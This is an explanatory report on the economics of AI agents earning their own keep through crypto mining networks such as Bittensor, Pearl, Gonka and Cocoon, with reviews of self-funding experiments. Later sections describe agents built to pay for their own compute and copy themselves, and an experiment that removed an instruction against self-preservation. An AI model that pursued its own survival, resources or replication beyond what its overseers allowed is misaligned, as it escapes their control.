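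The article is undated, and its figures do not show whether the day fell before or after the TAO halving of December 2025. The day must be later than February 2025, because the article includes Affine, which is subnet 120, and Bittensor had only 64 subnets until then. Miners were already receiving alpha, so the halving could have affected only alpha's price. The missing date matters more for converting the earnings into dollars, since TAO was worth about $275 in late March 2026 and $192 in mid-November.

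The snapshot counts income but not expenses, which School of Crypto acknowledges are large for compute miners. Ten TAO was worth $1,920 in November, enough to rent about 36 RTX Pro 6000s for a day. At the estimated Chutes income of $22.80 per card per day, a miner would need about 84 cards to earn that much. If it rented them all at retail prices, it would lose more than $2,600 a day, even though its income would be among the highest of any Bittensor miner.

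The highest individual earnings that day, 107.65 and 76.88 TAO, went to miners on Ridges and Affine, which reward better AI agents and models instead of GPU time.

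## What training work and coding competitions pay

Work that improves a coding agent or a model can pay far more per dollar of hardware than serving models does, but an entry may cost money and earn nothing. Collaborative training falls between serving and this kind of work, because miners need expensive GPUs and also earn more by using them well.

### Scoring strangers who train one model

Templar, subnet 3, was set up to pay anonymous miners to train a single language model over the internet. Each miner trains its own copy for a fixed time, then uploads a pseudo-gradient, which is a compressed summary of how the copy changed. All the miners then apply the average of the best uploads, so their copies match again before the next round.

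The validator can't watch anyone train, so it tests the uploads. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the scoring system, Gauntlet. Its main measure is the change in the model's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the miner's update, D is a random sample of the training data, and β is a small step size. If the loss is 2.50 before the update and 2.49 after it, the score is 0.01. An update that makes the model worse scores below zero.

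These scores vary a lot between rounds, and in the first live run the validators could test only five miners per round. Gauntlet therefore uses only the tested miners' ranking in each round to update a long-run rating for each of them. In a simulation, a miner that trained on twice as much data as the default soon had a clearly higher rating, while the rating of a miner that had fallen three rounds behind dropped.

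To catch miners who skip the training and upload a copy of somebody else's work, Gauntlet assigns each miner its own slice of data and checks whether the update helps more on that slice than on random data. An honest miner should usually pass, but a copier should pass only about half the time, which keeps the running average of its results near zero. Gauntlet multiplies the miner's rating by this average. It also cuts the average by a quarter each time a miner uploads late or falls out of sync with the shared model, so eight failures in a row reduce the average to about a tenth of what it was.

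Before dividing the pay, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and squares the results. If scores above the minimum rose in proportion to computing power, a miner with a tenth as many GPUs as another would receive a hundredth as much pay. The rule is meant to make someone with ten GPUs run one strong entry instead of ten weak ones, but it also puts an agent with a single rented GPU at a disadvantage.

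In the first run, miners trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. They could take part with one H100, which would cost about $94 a day to rent at November 2026 prices. During the first half, the model learned faster per round than a conventional run with the default amount of data. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that miners processed extra data or tuned their settings. If they are right, miners earned some reward for skill as well as for hardware.

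### What it cost to join Covenant-72B

The hardware for the next model cost much more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Open participation therefore produced a usable model, though it was well behind the best models of 2026.

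The organizers expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 GPUs. Renting eight at November's median price costs about $1,530 a day. The batch sizes and round times in the paper imply around 80 days of continuous training, so renting them for the whole run would have cost more than $120,000 at that price.

Not every participant's work went into the model. An average of 24.4 participants were active in each round, but Gauntlet accepted at most 20 updates, and 16.9 on average. The surplus was deliberate, so that spare participants could replace anyone who dropped out. All of them still had to pay for their GPUs, which came to about $37,000 a day in total. Templar's miners could receive 2,952 alpha a day under the default split, so alpha would have had to trade at about $12.70 to cover the group's GPU rent. Nobody seems to have published what individual participants earned.

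Participants also had to upload their work to their own storage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, so an agent would have needed an account there.

### When the subnet's owner left

Covenant, the company behind the subnets Templar, Grail and Basilica, left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network that was supposed to have no one in charge. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its community channels, deprecated its infrastructure and timed large token sales to pressure it. Steeves replied that he could not suspend emissions, but acknowledged selling some of his alpha. Dare and Steeves had co-authored the Gauntlet paper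 a year earlier.

Covenant sold all its tokens in the three subnets, and the tokens' prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately, according to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* (2026). TAO also fell, by 15% according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* and by 24% within hours according to Gaspar. If the 40% drop was measured in TAO, the worst-hit subnet token lost about half its dollar value.

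The exit probably had little effect on miners' current pay on Templar, because the subnet was already withholding nearly all of it after the big run. But it hurt miners who had kept their alpha. A miner who had paid for eight B200s and saved the alpha they earned could have lost half its value in a day, while one who sold every day would have kept the dollars.

Miners on many other subnets were also earning little or nothing by then. On 16 April, 67 of 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of miner pay, according to Gaspar, who founded a Bittensor data company and discloses that he gains from interest in the network. Only 20 burned none, though these counts predate the June penalty on burning.

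By May, other people had begun training a one-billion-parameter model on subnet 3. If its requirements are similar to those of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, an agent could take part with one H100 instead of eight B200s. The total pay would depend on the value of a token that had just lost its best-known backer.

Steeves responded to such exits by tying ownership of a subnet to locked tokens, so that investors could see an owner preparing to leave and move their support to "another team, or agent". Bittensor (2026) lists this form of ownership among its July releases. Since 14 August, an account has needed 18% of a subnet's locked stake to attempt a takeover, according to Own Your Mind (2026). A subnet can therefore survive its owner's departure, but the new owner may want different work from miners.

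### How Ridges picks one winner

Ridges, subnet 62, pays for software that fixes other software. Each entry is a Python program that selects which files to read, prompts a language model and turns the responses into a code change. Entrants write this program but don't train the model.

Ridges AI (2025), in *Open Source AI Agents Competing To Help You Code*, invites entrants to start from the leader's published code, improve it and submit the result. In 2025, an entrant needed only a Google login and $25 per submission, with no GPUs, according to Crucible Labs' *Betting on High-Margin Subnets*. (The article promotes contests of this kind and discloses an affiliated investment in TAO.)

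Screening machines first discard weak entries, and validators then run the rest in a sealed environment. According to TokenRadar's *Ridges AI (SN62)* (2026), the program can reach only two outside services, one that runs a language model and one that converts text into numbers for searching. The test problems come from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. An entry solves a problem if its change passes the project's own tests. In 2025 Ridges added problems from a second benchmark, Polyglot, to make it harder to win with a program tuned to one set of problems.

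A copy of the leader's code would score about the same as the original, so a challenger has to win by a set margin. RvCrypto's *Subnet 62 Ridges* describes a margin that shrinks over time, so a modest improvement can eventually win. Subnet 1 requires a score at least 1% above the leader's, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Current Competitions*. ORO, a contest for shopping agents, uses a fixed margin worth about one problem and pools scores from three races, which should reduce the effect of luck.

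The Ridges team then reads the top entry's code and could disqualify it. This is the only step where people look closely at the work. If they find nothing malicious, the entry's author receives the entire miner share until another entry takes the lead. AI-written code would hardly stand out, since many entrants presumably use AI to write theirs.

In February 2026, TAO Daily's *Ridges x Subnet Summer* reported that Ridges planned to make entrants pay directly for the language model their program uses during testing, and to turn recent real-world code changes into new problems. The team also wanted faster tests, because slow ones limited how many entrants could compete each day.

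### What the prize has been worth

At the default split, Ridges' winner receives 2,952 alpha a day if the subnet burns none of it, so the prize's dollar value depends on the alpha price. TAO Daily's *How Ridges’ Miners Are Earning Tens of Thousands in TAO Every Day* reports that in October 2025 the team put the top miner's income at more than $62,000 a day. The article attributes this to 25.92 tokens a day at $22 to $25 each, which would come to only about $600. At those prices, 2,952 alpha would be worth $65,000 to $74,000, so the dollar figure is plausible and the number of tokens is probably a mistake.

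Ridges' alpha peaked at $33.46 in August 2025. By 13 February 2026 it had fallen 88% to $3.96, and the full prize was worth about $11,700 a day. The top payment in the snapshot from School of Crypto was 107.65 TAO, or $20,700 at TAO's mid-November 2026 price, which is between the full prize's values at those two alpha prices.

Ridges was still active in 2026. In May, its token was among the three most widely held by large TAO investors, according to Gaspar, and in August Ridges still described its purpose on its code page as "incentivizing advanced coding agents". These facts don't show whether the winner-takes-all rule and the $25 fee are unchanged. If the owner has since cut the miners' share to the new minimum of 33%, the daily prize has fallen to 2,376 alpha.

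### The expected value of an entry

Suppose each entry costs c and has a chance q of taking the lead. The leader keeps the prize, worth V a day, for D days on average. The expected profit from an entry is

q × D × V − c

If n people enter each day and all have the same chance, one entry in n × D wins. Then q is 1/(nD), and the expected profit simplifies to

V/n − c

The length of the winner's reign doesn't change the average earnings per entry, because a longer reign makes the prize larger but means that more entries fail for each one that wins.

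RvCrypto and a supporting document from Ridges both report more than 300 new agents a day in 2025. An attempt costs about $50, which covers the $25 fee, $24 for a day of the agent's own inference, and a test run before submitting. TAO Daily's *Ridges (SN62) Has Achieved Open Source SOTA (State Of The Art)* priced a run on 500 problems at $1.26. The table uses 300 entries throughout, though the number probably changed as the prize did.

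| Prize used | Prize per day | Average income per entry | After $50 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, as the team reported it | $62,000 | $207 | +$157 |
| 107.65 TAO at $192 | $20,700 | $69 | +$19 |
| 2,952 alpha at February's price | $11,700 | $39 | −$11 |

In the middle row, an average entrant makes a profit in expectation, unlike the rented card on Chutes, but would still very likely go broke. If each leader lasts two days, an entry's chance of winning is 1 in 600. An agent with $1,500 could afford 30 attempts, which gives it about a 5% chance of winning at least once. If each leader lasted 12 hours, that chance would be 18%, but each win would pay a quarter as much.

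A skilled agent with ten times the average chance of winning would have a 40% chance of at least one win in 30 attempts, even with two-day reigns. One win would bring in about $41,000 before selling costs, enough to fund more than two years of daily attempts. Many of the 300 daily entries were probably small edits to the leader's code, so a careful entrant may well have had much better odds than average.

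Profits like those attract more entrants. With a $20,700 prize and a cost of $50 per entry, the average entry stops being profitable at 414 entries a day. If better AI cut the cost of writing an entry to $5, the total cost per entry would fall to about $30, and the break-even number would rise to 690. Cheaper coding lowers the agent's cost per attempt but also attracts more rivals, unless slow testing or a higher fee keeps them out.

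### Affine, Synth and Gittensor

Affine spread its rewards a little more widely than Ridges. School of Crypto groups both as subnets for agents and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Affine's top miner earned 76.88 TAO on the day of the snapshot, and three of its miners earned at least 10 TAO, compared with one on Ridges. The rewards for second or third place could have paid for an agent's inference many times over. But improving a model usually takes GPU time, so an attempt on Affine is likely to cost more than one on Ridges. On many of the subnets ranked 21st to 50th, one or two miners took all the rewards.

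Synth, subnet 50, rewards forecasts of asset prices. TAO Times reported in late 2025 that Synth had connected to Limitless, a prediction market, with a live record of profits and losses, and that customers could pay per call for its data. An agent with an unusually good forecast could also trade on it directly, but it would need capital and would risk more of its own money than if it sold the forecast to a subnet.

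Gittensor, subnet 74, pays for contributions to open-source software instead of places on a leaderboard. Many contributors can earn at once, so a moderately good agent has a better chance of regular income than on Ridges. However, project maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they can become a bottleneck if agents submit too many. An agent also needs a GitHub account to submit its work. In the February interview, a member of the Ridges team suggested that coding agents could mine such subnets themselves.

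buckZz7, in *Code Dojo*, offers a service of this kind on top of Gittensor. The user connects an AI model and a Bittensor wallet, sets daily and monthly spending limits, and lets the agent choose and attempt coding bounties. The project is at version 0.1 and had no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) on its page, so it probably had few users. The arrangement also keeps a human sponsor, who pays for the model whether or not the agent wins anything.

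ORO holds a race every day and pays the winner until someone wins the next one. A new contest like this with a small following may struggle to support the value of its prize, because subnets somewhat below Bittensor's emission gate keep only 15% to 30% of their price-based share of new TAO.

### Whether an AI agent would have an edge

Writing and testing code is one of the things AI agents do best, and Ridges gives them quick feedback. An agent can change its entry, run 500 problems for $1.26 and keep the change if the score improves. Twenty such experiments cost about $25. The agent doesn't have to rent a GPU, and it can stop for a week without losing a place in a server fleet. Entrants still had room for large improvements in August and September 2025, when the best score on SWE-bench rose from 54.4% to 73.6% in four weeks, according to TAO Daily.

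There may now be fewer improvements left to find. TAO Daily's *Ridges AI Sets a New Standard for Open-Source Coding Agents* reported in December 2025 that the leading agent solved about 96% of 135 Python problems from Polyglot, which left a challenger only about five more to solve. Ridges was adding harder problems, which restore some room for improvement but make practice on the old ones a less reliable guide to how an agent will perform.

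Rivals can use the same AI models as the agent, or better ones. A developer with a salary can have the strongest available model write an entry, while an agent trying to live on $24 a day of inference has to use a cheap one. Kata, an engine for running such contests, tests every entry on the same fixed model, so a bigger budget can help an entrant write the code but doesn't help during the evaluation. If two entrants ask the same model for improvements, they may get nearly the same one. Under the margin rule, only the first to submit is then paid, because the second entry doesn't beat the new leader by enough.

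The winning agent also loses its advantage once Ridges publishes its code, because every rival can start from it. The agent then has to find a further improvement to win again. ORO's release notes mention a five-day rule for revealing code, which would give the winner some time before others can build on its work. Even so, a contest with one prize pays one winner at a time, so copies of the agent would mostly compete with each other.

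## Networks that pay by other rules

A Bittensor miner earns nothing until validators have found it, tested it and broadly agreed on its score. Pearl, Gonka and Cocoon replace validators' scores with other checks. An agent on these networks doesn't have to wait for validators' approval, but it may need more money, hardware that meets stricter requirements, or paying customers.

### Pearl pays for matrix multiplication

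Pearl is a modified copy of Bitcoin whose main network launched on 27 April 2026, according to Hashrate Index. Bitcoin miners compute hashes, which are numbers calculated from data, until one falls below a target. Pearl miners must multiply large grids of numbers (matrices) to get their hashes. Most of the computing in language models is the same operation, so Pearl calls its test "proof of useful work".

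*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) describes the mining steps. The miner picks two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and commits to them with a hash, so that it can't swap them later. It adds noise derived from that hash, multiplies the noisy matrices piece by piece, and hashes the results. If a hash meets the target, the miner wins the block. Other computers then recalculate the winning piece to check it.

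The check proves that the miner did the multiplication, but not that anybody needed the result. Pearl's reference program fills the matrices with random numbers. Basu searched the leading mining program for text strings linked to AI inference and found none, but found 4,803 linked to mining. The paper's conclusion that the whole network does no useful AI work goes further than this evidence supports. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* describes an exception, an endpoint at the cloud provider Together AI where customers' inference also produces mining proofs. Basu disputes this, saying Together's inference runs separately from the mining.

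Miners' income therefore comes almost entirely from new tokens, called PRL. Supply is capped at 2.1 billion, and each block creates slightly fewer tokens than the one before, according to Lord of Pearls' *PEARL emission schedule*. At about 2,581 PRL per block and one block every 194 seconds, miners share roughly 1.15 million PRL a day. At June's price of $0.56, that was worth about $640,000, close to the value of Bittensor's 3,600 daily TAO in mid-November.

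### What the rush did to one card's income

Pearl attracted miners quickly, mostly on rented cloud GPUs. At the end of May, Tom's Hardware reported that estimated daily revenue from an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, had fallen from about $33.80 to $17.19. MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* put it at $6.91 in June. The table compares these figures with rents on the marketplace Vast.ai on 31 May, when renting an RTX 5090 cost at least $0.30 an hour, with a median of $1.20.

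| Estimate | Revenue per day | After the cheapest rent ($7.20) | After the median rent ($28.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $33.80 | +$26.60 | +$5.00 |
| End of May | $17.19 | +$9.99 | −$11.61 |
| June | $6.91 | −$0.29 | −$21.89 |

An agent that rented at the median price would have gone from a small profit to a heavy loss within weeks. This roughly fits the free-entry argument, but new miners don't explain the whole fall. PRL's price rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and then fell to $0.61 between 22 and 31 May, so the revenue estimates reflect both the entry of new miners and large price swings.

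New miners also seem to have pushed up GPU rents. Basu found that budget GPUs on Vast.ai became 38% more expensive after the leading mining program came out on 15 May, while the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. Data-center GPUs, Basu's comparison group, became 15% more expensive, and Basu attributes the difference of 23 percentage points to Pearl. Some people mined Pearl on H100s too, which would make this estimate too low. When others join, a miner on rented GPUs may therefore earn a smaller share of the tokens and also pay more rent.

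Basu's break-even table is more optimistic than the one above. In it, an RTX 3090, an older card, earns 0.26 PRL an hour. With PRL at $0.76, that almost exactly covers the card's rent of $0.20 an hour. This fits the paper's assumption of 800 blocks a day, but Pearl's target is 445, and a chain runs faster than its target only until the mining difficulty adjusts to the new miners. At 445 blocks a day, the card would earn about $0.11 an hour, $0.09 less than its rent.

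Basu's trial did even worse, recovering 17 cents per dollar of rent. About eight hours of mining on several rented RTX 3090s cost $5.70 and earned 1.2477 PRL, worth $0.95 at that price. Pools can be slow to credit new miners, so a longer run might have recovered more.

The price later rebounded. CoinGecko listed PRL at about $1.56 in July, after a high of $2.46. MiningBoard's June estimate implies that an RTX 5090 would earn 12.3 PRL a day. At July's price, that would have been worth $19 if nobody else had started mining, which is still less than the median rent in May. Renting out the card was also more profitable than mining with it in June, when MiningBoard listed a daily profit of $12.39 for renting out an RTX 5090 for AI work and $5.71 for mining Pearl.

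### An agent that mines while it thinks

Pearl lacks most of the entry barriers described for Bittensor. It has no slots, registration burn or immunity period. Miners can use containers on Runpod and Vast.ai, which Chutes doesn't allow. They can rent a card for an hour when mining is profitable and stop when it isn't. Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent could operate only when profitable, which is much more practical on Pearl than on a full Bittensor subnet.

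A clever agent has little room to gain an advantage on Pearl, because every hash has the same chance of winning whatever numbers the miner chooses. Only the speed and cost of the multiplication matter. Basu wrote a mining program that reached 87% of the leading program's speed on the same card. An agent could try to close or reverse a gap of that size, but even a 15% gain wouldn't cover the rent on a card that earns only a quarter of it.

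On Pearl, a GPU could earn back part of its cost while running the agent. A Pearl miner can in principle take its matrices from real inference, so an agent running an open model on its own GPU could produce mining proofs from the same computation. On Chutes, the agent would have to pay for compute to serve customers and separately for compute to run itself.

Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026), an AI-written summary of Pearl's November white paper, says that the protocol currently handles only exact whole-number multiplication. Support for the floating-point formats that many models use needs an upgrade and a vote. A card running a single agent, which writes one word at a time, also uses only a small part of its capacity for multiplication and would probably earn far less than a card that only mines. The scheme better suits a company serving thousands of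 customers at once. An agent might gain more as one of those customers, because Together AI set the price of its Pearl-backed model more than 25% below the usual rate.

### Gonka measures computing power once a day

Gonka is a network for inference on open models. Its operators, called hosts, receive new GNK tokens in proportion to their computing power. Gonka measures this power once per epoch (about a day) in a "Sprint", a short burst of computation in which all hosts take part. The result sets each host's weight for the next epoch. Between Sprints, hosts answer customers' requests, and other hosts rerun a random sample of those requests to catch cheating.

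An agent there would know its income in advance more precisely than on Bittensor, because no validator's opinion enters into it. Gonka's *Rewards* gives the number of new tokens per epoch as

reward = 323,000 × exp(−0.000475 × epochs since launch)

which halves about every four years. At epoch 474, on 30 November 2026, the formula gives about 258,000 GNK. The network then had the equivalent of 1,223 H100s, so each earned about 211 GNK a day, plus a share of customers' fees.

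A machine must have at least 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, or four H100s. Renting four H100s at November's median price costs $376 a day, and they would earn about 844 GNK a day. Before fees, GNK would have to sell for about 45 cents to cover the rent.

But the host can't sell its GNK when it earns it. As of March 2026, Gonka spread each day's pay evenly over the following 180 days. A host that earns E a day therefore has only

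E × d / 180

to spend on day d, until day 180. If the four H100s earned exactly their rent, the agent would need about $34,000 to get through those first six months. Even if they earned twice their rent, it would need almost $17,000, and it would carry the risk of a fall in GNK the whole time. The comparable figure for the newcomer in the earlier Bittensor example was $300.

Gonka's *FAQ* also says that a host that deposits no GNK as collateral has only 20% of its weight counted, which cuts its new tokens to roughly a fifth. Earnings that are still locked don't count as collateral, so a newcomer has to get GNK from somebody else or wait for its own to unlock.

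A host that misses more than about 10% of its requests in an epoch forfeits all its pay for that epoch and part of its collateral. A host also loses an epoch's pay for good if its control server stays offline through the next epoch, even if its GPUs did all their work. An agent that can repair its own servers at any hour would have an advantage over an inattentive human.

In late November 2026, the agent's largest problem would have been selling GNK at all. On 18 November, an attacker exploited the bridge that connects Gonka to the Ethereum blockchain. CoinLab's *Gonka bridge exploit* (2026) reports a preliminary loss estimate of $1.05 million and the creation of 22 million Ethereum tokens that were supposed to represent GNK but had none behind them, equal to about 85 days of the network's output. On 30 November, Gonka's website still listed the bridge as paused and carried a warning not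 to trade GNK until further notice. A host could still earn tokens, but it had no safe way to sell them to pay its rent. A newcomer would also have struggled to buy the roughly 10 GNK it needs for fees before it can start.

### Cocoon pays from customers' money

Cocoon runs on TON, a blockchain closely linked to the messaging app Telegram. Customers pay for each request in TON's existing currency, so the payments create no new tokens. According to Cocoon, the customer's software prepays a proxy, which picks a GPU owner (a "worker") and forwards the request. When the worker returns the answer, it receives the payment minus the proxy's commission.

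Cocoon uses attestation instead of scoring, although its proxies also track how quickly and reliably each worker responds. According to its guide, GPU owners need an Intel processor with confidential computing and an H100 or newer GPU, requirements similar to those of the stricter Bittensor subnets. They also need an access token from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, but the guide lists no deposit or entry fee.

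Unlike miners on Chutes, workers can set a price multiplier, so an efficient agent could undercut its rivals. The drawback is that a GPU without requests earns nothing. At the August price of DeepSeek V4 Flash on Chutes, $0.44 per million tokens of text read, a worker would have to process about 214 million tokens a day to cover an H100's rent of $94. That is nearly 2,500 tokens a second, day and night, before the commission. (Written text earns more per token but takes longer to produce.)

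HODL FM reports that Telegram was Cocoon's first major customer, which suggests substantial demand but also heavy dependence on one company. According to Cocoon's documentation, the Cocoon team still runs all the proxies and controls the list of approved software, so the team could cut off an agent much more easily than a scattered group of validators could.

Income from customers also falls when inference gets cheaper. By late October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported that earnings on Darkbloom, another network that sells inference, had dropped to $1.23 a day. That wouldn't cover the $1.50 of inference that the agent on Chutes needed each day to monitor its server. Cheaper inference would also lower that bill, but not the rent on the GPU.

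### Tokens for solving puzzles

A few small projects pay agents directly for reasoning. On BOTCOIN, an agent reads a long document, answers questions about it and writes a short text that meets exact conditions, such as a word count or a prime number derived from the answers. BOTCOIN checks the text with fixed rules rather than an AI grader. The agent needs no GPU of its own and can buy inference anywhere, so a capable model seems to have an advantage.

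However, capital matters more. An agent must stake 5 million BOTCOIN before it can earn anything, and then gets 100 credits per solution. With 100 million staked, it gets 2,200 credits for the same solution. It also needs an account with Bankr, a wallet service that accepts an e-mail address or an X login.

The credits convert into BOTCOIN, which somebody has to buy, and the design includes no customer who pays for solved puzzles. Suppose, for illustration, that the token's trading pool held $50,000 on each side. If nobody bought, one agent selling $78 worth of tokens a day, at the starting price, would push the price down about 9% in a month. Ten such agents would push it down 54%. A pool of that size could cover one agent's bills for a while, but it couldn't support many agents.

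Miners can't yet earn BAUD, another puzzle token. BaudCoin's *BAUD Miner Kit* includes a working demonstration, but lists live mining and payouts as blocked until the project deploys its server and contracts.

### The networks compared

| Network | Test of work | Main source of the money | Main barrier to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor (Chutes) | Validators' scores | New tokens | Retail GPU rent is well above the average card's pay |
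| Pearl | Recalculation of a matrix multiplication | New tokens | Rent exceeds revenue once enough miners join, and skill adds little |
| Gonka | Daily burst of measured computing, with spot checks on answers | New tokens, plus customers' fees | Six months of locked pay, collateral and a suspended bridge |
| Cocoon | Attestation of hardware and software | Customers | A confidential-computing server that earns only when requests arrive |
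| BOTCOIN | Fixed rules applied to puzzle answers | Token rewards, with no paying customers | A large stake and a market of unknown depth |

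## What happened when agents tried to pay their own way

Nobody seems to have published accounts that show an AI agent covering all its costs by mining. The agents with the best-known claim to being self-supporting were funded by trading profits. The most carefully documented experiment tried other kinds of work and needed an allowance from its researchers. In each case it matters who supplied the starting money, what earned the income, whether the accounts include every cost, how long the agent ran and who checked.

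### Steeves's six agents

In May 2026, Jacob Steeves, the Bittensor co-founder known online as Const, was reportedly running six agents that paid for themselves. According to TAO Daily's *How to Build Self-Running AI Agents on Bittensor*, two did machine-learning research, one cloned software, one mined TAO, and two traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The traders started with about $10,000. Their profits went into TAO, which paid for all six agents' compute and inference from Chutes, Targon, Lium and Basilica.

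The group therefore spent its money on Bittensor but earned it elsewhere. TAO Daily says the traders supported the researchers and the software cloner, which were unprofitable. It gives no earnings for the traders or the miner, and doesn't say what the six agents cost to run or how long they had been running. In *Arbos*, Steeves, writing as unconst, describes the agents' software as a loop that keeps passing a written goal to a coding agent, with a chat bot attached. There seem to be no published financial accounts for the agents.

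Without financial accounts, even a long run would be weak evidence that the agents paid their own way. TAO Daily suggests a budget of $20 to $200 a month for a starter set-up. At $200 each, the six agents would cost $1,200 a month, and the traders would have to make 12% a month on $10,000 to cover that. If they made nothing, the $10,000 would still pay the bills for eight months.

Steeves had supplied the capital and could still give the agents instructions by chat. He also gains if people believe agents can support themselves on Bittensor. The claim could still be true, since two traders could well have had a profitable few months, but it needs figures to back it up.

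### What trading agents usually earn

There are much better figures for other people's trading agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two fleets that their own company ran. In the first, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each account traded memecoins (tokens with no business behind them) for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account kept 49% of its value. The conditions were harsh, with a 2.3% fee on every trade and a rule that periodically eliminated the weakest token.

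The second fleet resembles Steeves's traders more closely. Its agents traded on Hyperliquid from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts that started with $10,000 each. In the week to 15 August, 15% of the 117 active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary accounts on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders did. But the simulation also overstated the agents' results, because it left out some of the costs of real trading. Fees explain only part of the losses. Up to late July, the fleet was down $217,000 with fees and would have been down $148,000 without them.

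The agents took too much risk for anything that has to live on its savings. Their median position was five times as large as the money behind it, in both calm and volatile markets. At that ratio, a price fall of about 20% wipes out the money behind the position. The exchange forcibly closed 3.2% of positions, and these accounted for 74% of all the money lost. About half of the positions that were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day closed at a loss.

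A stronger model might not help much. When Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 recorded situations, they found no statistically detectable difference in decision quality. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six agents on stocks and found that a simple trend-following rule made more money than any of them. ("Alpha" here means return from skill, not a subnet token.) Some of the six beat a fund that tracks the American stock market. They earned as much without news headlines, so they probably wasted much of what they spent on reading the news.

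Those six were general-purpose agents with no special data or forecasts. Steeves's traders train their own forecasting models, so they may do better. The benchmark paper classes an agent with its own edge as a different kind of system. Still, an agent whose best strategy is a simple rule needs hardly any reasoning, and its income depends mostly on how much money somebody gave it to invest.

### Agents that mine subnets

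Synth City is a group of agents built to mine Synth, the subnet that pays for price forecasts. TAO Daily's *Synth City Sets the Blueprint for Agentic Mining on Bittensor* describes agents that plan experiments, train forecasting models, find out why a run failed and publish the best result. They rented GPUs from Basilica and bought inference from Chutes. One snapshot listed 26 experiments, of which 15 succeeded and the other 11 presumably used GPU time too.

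The best forecasting model scored 0.444 on an error measure where lower is better. We can't estimate Synth City's income from this score without knowing how rival miners scored, because its pay depends on beating them. TAO Daily doesn't report the rivals' scores or any earnings or costs. Relying on other subnets for supplies is also risky. Covenant, which ran Basilica, left Bittensor about a month after the article appeared.

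A second guide, TAO Daily's *How to Mine a Bittensor Subnet with an AI Agent*, describes hosted agents that choose their own subnet, register and keep adjusting their work in response to validators' scores. A person puts the first money into the agent's wallet and may have to supply access to outside services. The guide warns that early attempts may fail but recommends the method "even without early rewards". It counts joining several subnets and gradually rising in the rankings as progress. That could be an expensive way to learn for an agent on a budget, since joining five subnets at the $96 burn used earlier would cost $480 before any of them paid anything.

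Both guides are evidence that agents can do much of a miner's technical work, which lowers labor costs. But labor was already a small part of the cost of mining on a rented GPU, and easier set-up lets more miners join.

Newer projects make similar promises. According to buckZz7, Code Dojo tells users on its page that their AI "earns while you sleep". *Kata*, the contest engine, is meant to offer "one-click mining", which would let anyone enter the best agent from its contests in a supported subnet. In August 2026 it ran on one subnet, Bitsec, where agents look for serious security flaws in blockchain programs. But if many people entered the same agent, they would mostly compete with each other.

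*Automaton*, by AI Explorer, describes software from Conway Research that goes further. It is meant to earn cryptocurrency, pay for its own compute and copy itself. Nobody seems to have published the income and costs of agents on any of these three systems.

### OpenLife's agents and their allowance

The best-documented attempt at self-funding comes from artificial-life researchers in Japan. In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues gave six agents memory, internet access and a budget that shrank with every call to a language model. An agent that used up its budget would "die". Four of the six ran on commercial models from Anthropic and Google, one on a model from OpenAI and one on a small open model.

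The researchers set a starting balance of $600 and planned to let the agents run until it was gone. None of the six earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day instead. In mid-June, on its 85th day, an agent called sami sold a copy of a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5. This was the first income any of the agents had earned on its own initiative, and it equalled eight hours of the allowance.

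Some of the early spending was wasted. The software woke an agent every five minutes, so the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. If each waking cost five cents, the total would be $14.40 a day. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval. An agent that supports itself would have to notice such a mistake before it ran out of money.

The agents' trouble earning money was harder to fix. They ran into phone checks, tests meant to keep out bots, and payment channels that blocked them. People had to create the agents' accounts and repair failures, and the budget didn't include this labor. When the agents posted in bulk, few people responded, and someone dismissed the posts as "slop". One agent ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. It suffered no serious loss, but an agent with a wallet could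 lose everything that way.

Masumori and colleagues also blame the agents' limited abilities. They found that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. They had removed a standing instruction against self-preservation, so that kind of caution is unlikely to be the main explanation. A subnet publishes its task and scoring rule, so it might suit such an agent better than the open internet. The ways of earning that the researchers described did not include mining, so their experiment can't show whether it would.

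In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran a simulation in which the work was well defined. Six agents in each of 12 simulated worlds started with 38 units of energy, spent 3 units a day plus 0.08 per model call, and could earn more by solving security puzzles. They solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 they were charged. They survived 11 days on average, compared with the eight or so they would have lasted at that rate of spending without earning anything. If all six agents in a world had survived and solved all three puzzles on offer each day, they would have earned about 2.4 times what they spent, at the same rate of spending. The researchers invented the prices, so the shortfall can't be converted into dollars, but it suggests that a published task isn't enough if the agent usually fails at it.

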